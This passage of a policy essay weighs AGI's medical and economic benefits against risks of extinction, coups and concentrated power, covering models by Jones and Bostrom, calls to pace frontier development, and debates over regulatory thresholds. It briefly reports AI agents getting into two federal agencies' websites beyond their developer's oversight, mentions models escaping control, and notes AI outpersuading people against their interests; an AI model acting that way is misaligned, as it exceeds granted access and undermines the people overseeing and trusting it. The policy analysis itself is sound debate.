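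There is some good evidence for this. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested software that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Nicholas Otis and colleagues had less encouraging results when they gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference to performance on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Expert help may be most useful to people who can already tell good advice from bad.

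It also gives people a kind of power that depends on institutions. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her eviction is illegal can stop it only if a court will hear her case. Karpathy himself expected the situation to change once money could buy much better AI, and the leading companies already keep their strongest models to themselves.

### The patient and her grandson

The benefits and dangers, even if both are real, affect people differently. A 75-year-old with early Alzheimer's could gain enormously from fast progress, could die if it were delayed, and would spend few years under a bad government. Her 15-year-old grandson would probably live to see most of the new treatments even if they came ten years late, but if haste led to a bad government, he might spend 65 years without freedom or a say in how his country was run.

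People who die while others wait for safer AI can't be brought back, and a regime defended by obedient machines might never fall, so the risk of permanent loss is a reason for speed as well as caution. But a late cure would still help everyone alive when it arrived, while a permanent regime would also harm everyone born after it took power.

Some of the benefits don't require the dangers. A country can let laboratories use AI to design drugs while forbidding its police to buy armed drones. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would have to be a very general system, since it would plan experiments, invent methods and direct staff, but people could use it to cure cancer without also putting it in charge of collecting taxes. Getting the cures without the loss of jobs is much harder, because a system that can do all of a biologist's mental work can probably do an accountant's too.

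### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to compare the benefits and dangers in the same terms. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Judging by what they will pay to avoid danger, Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. AI adds 10%, so using it is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and people shouldn't use it at all.

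In the first case they should still stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to money as people get richer. How soon depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra money loses its value as income rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. With a γ of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

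Jones also worked out the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for various benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and lives twice as long | Infinite income, but no longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because extra income soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer lives justify far more risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. Jones finds the results for a γ near 1 unappealing, and I agree, because hardly anyone would accept a 93% chance of extinction for any amount of money. If γ is higher, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical forecasts like Amodei's.

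Jones left out the possibility that waiting, or spending money on safety, might reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he argued that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk would usually be worthwhile. For comparison, he estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of its income to deal with Covid, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people.

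### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who has to decide when to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting isn't safe either. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

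That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, people should keep waiting as long as safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that they die in the meantime and miss a successful launch. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
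|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

(A yearly fall of 10% takes a 20% risk to 18% after one year, not to 10%.) If safety research progresses very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and if it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

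Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

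In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom advised forum readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers. The 97% is especially fragile because it depends on counting the 1,400th year of a life as worth as much as next year. Bostrom also tried giving later years less weight, which made the results more cautious but didn't change the general recommendation.

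### Powerless but comfortable

Jones and Bostrom both weigh benefits against death. Most of the arguments about power and work instead end with people alive, and perhaps rich and healthy, but with no influence over what happens to them. Bostrom's method would treat this as a small loss. If people lived comfortably for 1,400 years without any say, refusing AGI would be better for them only if each of those years were worth less than 3% of a year today. He notes that the acceptable risk of a misaligned superintelligence might even be 100%, since it might not kill everyone.

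This reasoning assumes that the comfort would last. People without power couldn't ensure that their medicine kept coming, just as Omanis couldn't ensure that their ruler kept spending oil money on their health. If people without power had a 5% chance each year of losing their comfortable lives for good, those lives would last about 20 years on average, half the 40 years they can expect now. With a yearly chance of 1%, the average would be about 93 years, and the bargain would look attractive again. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how secure the comfort is, which neither model includes.

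The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to guaranteed comfort. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Many people share this intuition, but it doesn't settle how many years of life a dying patient should give up for everyone's freedom.

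### A worked example of delay

A simpler calculation can cover any kind of loss. Let B be the benefit if AGI goes well, L the loss if it goes badly and p the chance that it goes badly. Going ahead now is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. Suppose a delay reduces the benefit by an amount c, perhaps because some people die before the cures arrive, but also reduces the chance of a bad outcome from p to q. The delay is worthwhile if

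(p − q) × (B + L) > (1 − q) × c

Say that the benefit is 100, the delay costs 5, and the chance of a bad outcome is 10% without it.

| Chance of a bad outcome after the delay | The delay is worthwhile if the loss is |
|---|---|
| 10% | never |
| 9% | more than 355 |
| 8% | more than 130 |
| 5% | any size |

Someone who thinks comfortable powerlessness is a mild loss, say 20, would reject a delay that lowered its chance to 8%. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad as success is good, a loss of 1,000, would accept a delay that lowered the chance only to 9%. Both should accept a delay that halved the danger and reject one that didn't reduce it. The decision therefore depends on how much safer the delay would make things. Public arguments are mostly about p, but even if p were 50%, a delay that didn't lower it would only lead to more deaths.

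Time alone does little to prevent a coup or to stop governments from neglecting people they don't need. A year's delay would help if, for example, a parliament used it to decide who may command police robots. But a delay could also increase the danger. Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. He adds that the body enforcing a pause might help to make a country more totalitarian. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay may also leave people exposed for longer to other catastrophes, such as engineered viruses, that superintelligence could help prevent.

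### Whose claims count most?

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so how they weigh the benefits against the dangers depends on whom they count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper counts only people alive now and mostly recommends delays of a few years at most.

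If outcomes are judged by total welfare, most people may also have only a weak claim to power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should share power for the future to go as well as possible. A larger group is more likely to include someone strongly committed to the right values, and its members can challenge each other's mistakes, but it is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy things. In these models, the best number is between 10,000 and a million people, so more than 99.9% of humanity could be excluded from power with little loss of total welfare. The essay doesn't recommend this. It notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and often illegitimate, and that the best number is probably higher for reasons the models omit.

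Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality can help explain what that calculation misses. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, not how much each of them has. On this view, people who would lose their standing as equals should have priority even if their incomes rose. But dying people also have a strong claim to priority, and Bostrom uses it to argue for speed. Whether putting the worst off first supports delay or speed therefore depends on whether citizens without influence are worse off than patients without a cure.

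Others think superintelligence should be developed only if the people affected agree. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the foundations of modern AI. Requiring consent fits the idea that nobody should gamble with other people's lives. However, the patients who will die during a ban haven't consented to it either. A vote could settle the matter within one country, but the result would also affect billions of people who couldn't take part.

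William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put more weight on being able to correct mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they answer the objection that people should focus on alignment and leave all other problems to an aligned superintelligence. They think this would work for some problems, but not for those that arise before a superintelligence exists. For example, one might be excellent at writing constitutions, but if a group had already used weaker AI to seize power, that group would be giving it instructions.

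The worked example shows that keeping options open can be valuable. If the benefit is 100, the loss is 1,000 and the chance of a bad outcome is 10%, going ahead is worth −10 on average, so never building AGI would be better. But suppose a delay for further study reduced the benefit to 95 and revealed for certain how things would turn out. People could then go ahead only in the good case, which would be worth 85.5 on average (90% of 95). No real study would be that reliable, but even a moderately good one could be worth waiting for when the loss is permanent. People who disagree about almost everything else can support this kind of delay, as long as they would act on what they learned.

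### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI companies to be more careful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The same year, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, so its poll calls for more caution than the others.

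People may want caution partly because they expect less from AI than the companies do. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 in *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In the terms of the worked example, the public seems to expect a smaller B. People who came to expect cures within a decade might accept more risk, though they might also take the dangers more seriously.

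People also distinguish between uses of AI. Two thirds of Americans in Pew's survey thought it should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, while most thought it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. Many of them seem to want the medical benefits without handing over control, which is for the most part technically possible.

### Company staff and leaders ask for a slower pace

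In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories warned that automated research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but didn't say when anyone should use it. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further by describing the statement as a call for a slowdown.

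Amodei did call for a slowdown that September. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

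In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Two or three months is short even by Bostrom's standards, but the wait would come when a new system was available to study, which is when Bostrom expects a delay to achieve most.

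Critics ask who would benefit from such laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford expensive required testing more easily than a new one can. But a self-interested proposal can still be right, and Amodei's plan would give the government real power over Anthropic too.

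The plan would reduce some dangers more than others. A government with the power to block risky training could stop a company from secretly getting far ahead, if its inspectors found out in time. But a president could also use that power to threaten any company that refused to supply obedient drones.

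## Is AGI a distinct risk, or more of the AI already in use?

A law that lets a government block risky AI training has to specify which training is risky. Amodei's plan targets the most advanced models, which makes sense only if they bring dangers that ordinary AI doesn't. Many people doubt this, including some who worry a great deal about AI.

Someone who calls AGI a distinct risk may mean that it would cause harms no weaker AI could cause, that it would make familiar harms much larger, or that it needs its own rules. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Nuclear weapons kill people with blast and fire, as ordinary bombs do, but countries wrote separate treaties for them because they are so much more destructive. AGI could also need separate rules without causing any new kind of harm. And a new kind of harm might need no new rules, or only better enforcement of old ones.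 For example, a president who used machines to stage a coup would already be breaking the law.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes one of the most detailed cases for treating AGI separately in *Keep the Future Human*. He reads AGI as autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (skill at mental work). Many systems have two of these properties. A self-driving car is skilled and autonomous, but does only one job. A program that only answers questions may be general and highly intelligent, but somebody has to act on its answers. A simple personal assistant could be general and autonomous without being intelligent enough to run a company.

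People have all three, and Aguirre argues that this combination makes them hard to replace. A machine that had all three at the level of top experts could take over whole jobs, not just some of the tasks in them. It could even supervise the other machines.

This matters for power because rulers need many different kinds of people. Suppose a president who wants to cancel an election needs ten groups to cooperate, such as soldiers, railway staff and central bankers, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 89%. If specialised AI replaces five of the groups, it falls to 67%, and with nine replaced it is still 20%. It reaches zero only when machines can do the work of all ten. (Like the earlier sum about plotters, this assumes that each group decides independently.)

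But the same example weakens the case for a sharp line between AGI and other AI. The danger grows with each group that machines replace, and ten specialised systems would serve the president as well as one general system. Aguirre could reply that ten specialised systems would take years to develop, with the public seeing each one arrive, while a general system could fill all ten roles as soon as it was good enough. How much warning people got would then depend on how quickly institutions could deploy it.

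### Four harms, with and without AGI

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre says he thinks a danger from AGI is a serious problem if very capable, autonomous and general AI would allow it "in a way or at a scale" that would otherwise be impossible, someone would benefit from causing it, and existing institutions would not prevent it.

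These questions help to identify dangers, but the first treats a new way of causing harm and a larger scale of harm as the same thing. A better test of whether AGI is a distinct risk is to ask whether narrower AI could cause the harm, and then whether generality would change the harm's kind or only its size. Here, a harm changes in kind if something that used to limit it disappears, and only in size if that limit weakens.

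Surveillance doesn't require AGI. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used software that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and picked out people to investigate. A more general system could also read everyone's messages and follow up whatever looked suspicious. If it replaced the people who run surveillance, it could remove the chance that one of them would expose it, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when he revealed that the American government was collecting millions of people's phone records.

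Biased official decisions need even less technology. To help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, the Dutch tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A general system might make biased decisions in more offices and justify them more persuasively, but a parent who lost her benefits would suffer the same injustice.

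Narrow machines can also destroy an occupation. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators, most of them young women, between 1920 and 1940. Many existing operators ended up in worse jobs or out of work, but later generations of young women were about as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because offices and restaurants hired them instead. AGI with good robots could do the office and restaurant jobs too.

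Specialised drones might be enough to occupy a parliament in a coup, but they couldn't pay pensions or run the central bank afterwards. Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed at that stage.

| Harm | Could narrower AI cause it? | What generality would change |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Yes, and it already does | Mostly its size, though fewer people could expose it |
| Biased official decisions | Yes, and even simple formulas have done so | Its size |
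| Job loss | Yes, in particular occupations | Its kind, if displaced workers have no other jobs to move to |
| A coup | Perhaps the seizure of power | Its kind, if the new rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation |

Even where generality changes the kind of harm, waiting for AGI before acting would be a mistake. If a parliament waited to regulate armed drones until they were generally intelligent, it might by then have lost the power to regulate anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that danger comes from a combination of properties, but points out that quite limited systems can be hard to control if people use enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

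### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against treating AGI as a separate danger is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world. They think both optimists and pessimists are wrong to imagine AI as a rival species that is highly autonomous and superintelligent.

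Their argument starts from how inventions spread. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, some people begin using them, and eventually organisations change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They had to redesign the whole factory around many small motors, and it took about 40 years for electricity to raise productivity much. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product, which tests of the model don't reveal. For example, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

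Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. They distinguish intelligence from power, which depends on things like money, equipment and legal authority, and they argue that people can decide how much of these to give a machine. Companies can monitor AI systems, limit their access, and build in ways to stop them. Firms that trusted unreliable AI too much would lose money, so they have a commercial reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying and supervising what AI does to become a large part of many people's jobs.

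Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss the worries about power and inequality. They think restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies could itself concentrate power, so they prefer to make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks. This is a serious objection to giving AGI its own rules, because those rules might cause the concentration of power they were meant to prevent.

They have since clarified the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which emphasises that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It also warns that readers who accepted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it, since the argument is about how technology spreads, not how good any one model is. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such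 as AI that recursively improves itself. His talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and thinks people should build skills that complement AI.

### How the normal view has fared in 2026

So far, the evidence on adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view in most of the economy. The Danish and American employment studies found effects that were small or limited to young workers, though most of that evidence predates 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

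Software is an exception to slow adoption. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Narayanan acknowledged in Seoul that AI was improving very rapidly at programming and AI research, and that his own field was having to adapt first. His theory can explain this, because programmers can test code in seconds and don't have to rebuild a factory to use a new tool. But the companies building AI are therefore among the fastest to adopt it. If one of them got far ahead of the others, slow adoption in hospitals would do little to restrain it.

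The essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That now looks doubtful, because Claude did better than professional fundraisers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, although giving a few pence to charity isn't quite the same as being tricked.

There is also some evidence against the claim about control. OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons to keep track of its agents, but outside researchers discovered that the agents had got into two federal agencies' websites. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is harder to interpret. Doubling the pace is a smaller change than the break with the past Narayanan has in mind, though it could be an early stage of one.

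Even if he and Kapoor are right about control, they have mainly answered the fear that machines will act against everyone's wishes. AI is still under human control when a president commands a fleet of obedient drones and, formally, when an official has 24 seconds to approve each benefits ruling. Their claim that adoption will be slow is a better answer to the concern about concentrated power, because it would give voters and courts time to respond. How much better depends on whether armies and ministries adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, and governments that fear their rivals may move faster.

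The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. If companies can record people doing any task and train a model on the recordings, it is hard to name a task that AI could never learn. This is a good argument against assuming permanent limits, but it doesn't address whether people will let machines do the task. A court, for example, can insist on a human judge however good an AI judge would be.

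### Does talk of AGI cause harm?

Some critics think the idea of AGI does damage whether or not anyone builds it. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, including Eryk Salvaggio, describe six traps that come from making AGI the field's central goal. One is an illusion of consensus, since people who use the term may want quite different things. Another is treating AGI as a purely technical aim, when choosing it also involves political and ethical values. A third is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. They want researchers to name more specific goals, pursue a wider variety of them, and let more people help choose.

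The events of 2026 support part of the critics' argument, since experts couldn't agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The benefits office would also have a generality debt if it bought a model that had passed tests in mathematics and law, because nobody would have checked how it ruled on back pain claims. But the pursuit of general systems, even with a vague goal, has produced more capable machines than the critics' argument might suggest. Astra, for example, can handle both tax returns and advanced mathematics.

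In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that calling a machine "superhuman" because it outperforms people at economically valuable work reduces being human to completing tasks efficiently. People who come to see themselves that way may hand over decisions more readily. Her criticism closely fits OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it is weaker against definitions that make no claim about what matters in a person. An employer could also replace staff without believing that the machine was human in any sense.

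The promise of AGI also helps companies raise money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the promise of transforming society is central to AI companies' pitch to investors. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded the companies' predictions as marketing spin. In November 2026, Salvaggio pointed out that METR's report on Anthropic came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The timing is a reason to check the evidence carefully, which the redactions make difficult, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

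Governments also use this language for their own purposes. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever won it would win. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such terms distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern and policy. A government that believes a single race will decide everything can use that belief as an excuse to exempt those competing in it from ordinary law.

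Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) directly tested the related claim that fear of future AI distracts people from present harm, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present ones such as bias and misinformation. The claim could still be true of parliaments, because lawmakers have limited time to deal with the risks they worry about.

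Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests that people who say "AGI" should name the milestone that concerns them and explain why it matters. It might be AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, AI that can maintain its own supply of energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. The ability to adapt to new work matters most for the arguments about jobs. A coup would require a different capability, which is replacing the people who might refuse to take part.

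### What 272 experts worried about

Experts can compare the dangers of AI without first agreeing on what AGI is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risks to rate 24 of them. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

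For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and again assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

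| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Of all participants, 23.5% put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of them. One participant said that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means alone.

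Loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI and becoming less capable as a result, was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns. Participants gave it a 5% to 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if pragmatic efforts were made. The five-year limit may partly explain these results, since a benefits office could lose its trained staff over that time without anything that looked like a catastrophe.

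The 18% estimate for power centralisation covers more than dictatorship, because Saeri and colleagues included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits in the risk, and a financial loss alone could count as catastrophic. The estimate ranges from 12% to 25%, and the five most severe risks have almost identical average scores. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks are probably more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do.

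None of the 24 risks was AGI as such, so the study doesn't show how much of the danger participants would attribute to general systems. But for nearly every risk, they gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, a high or primary share of the responsibility for dealing with it. This partly supports special duties for those developers, even if nobody can say which of their models counts as AGI.

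### What could a rule attach to?

AI's abilities are so uneven, as Astra's test results show, that there may never be a day when everyone agrees AGI has arrived. In an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is therefore not a clear or actionable threshold.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use AGI as a threshold in their contracts. Their early agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and let OpenAI's board decide when it had been reached. According to *Keep the Future Human*, leaked documents reportedly defined AGI as AI that generated 100 billion dollars in revenue for OpenAI, which would measure sales more than intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even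 if the panel verified one. They changed the terms again in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of the progress of OpenAI's technology. Those payments didn't change when OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era that September.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing power, which developers can estimate before training starts. A rule can also depend on what people use a system for.

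| Rule | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powerful general models | More than 10^25 operations in training | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | More than 10^27 operations | Nobody may build the system |
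| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as deciding who gets public benefits | The system needs human oversight, records and risk controls |

Computing power is a crude measure of risk, as Aguirre admits, because it only roughly indicates ability, which only roughly indicates risk. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the European threshold. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at the same rate, after about nine months a developer could match GPT-4 while staying under the threshold. After two and a half years, a cap would have to be ten times lower to rule out the same abilities. The EU allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and include smaller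 models that it considers dangerous enough.

Neither law's computing threshold addresses the seizure of power. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A bloodless coup would not qualify. The European law doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to military drones that obey a president, however general their AI was.

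Aguirre would make developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and some executives could face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system lacked one of these three properties, or was safely under control, would face ordinary liability. This would encourage companies to build tools that need people. However, a customer can often make a passive model more autonomous by connecting it to other software, and Aguirre notes that improving one property tends to improve the others. Liability also does little about job loss, because an employer who replaces staff with a machine is using it as intended.

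Testing for a specific ability, as Toner's advice implies, avoids some of these problems but doesn't end disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy already has thresholds of this kind, and people could still dispute when its models had crossed them.

Regulating the role a machine takes over may work better for the dangers in this debate. A parliament could require its own approval before the police use any machine that can arrest or shoot people, however the machine was trained. It could also require the benefits office to keep enough trained staff to check a sample of rulings each day. Neither rule needs a definition of AGI, and both could be in force before anyone builds it.

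That approach wouldn't help with the gradual loss of income, since no single replacement does much harm. A government could instead respond automatically once the loss reached a set level. American states already extend unemployment benefits this way when unemployment gets high enough. A law could raise the tax on capital and pay the proceeds into a public fund whenever labour's share of national income fell below, say, 50%. Economists would argue about how to measure the share, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence the measurement. But the law would take effect even if they still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.
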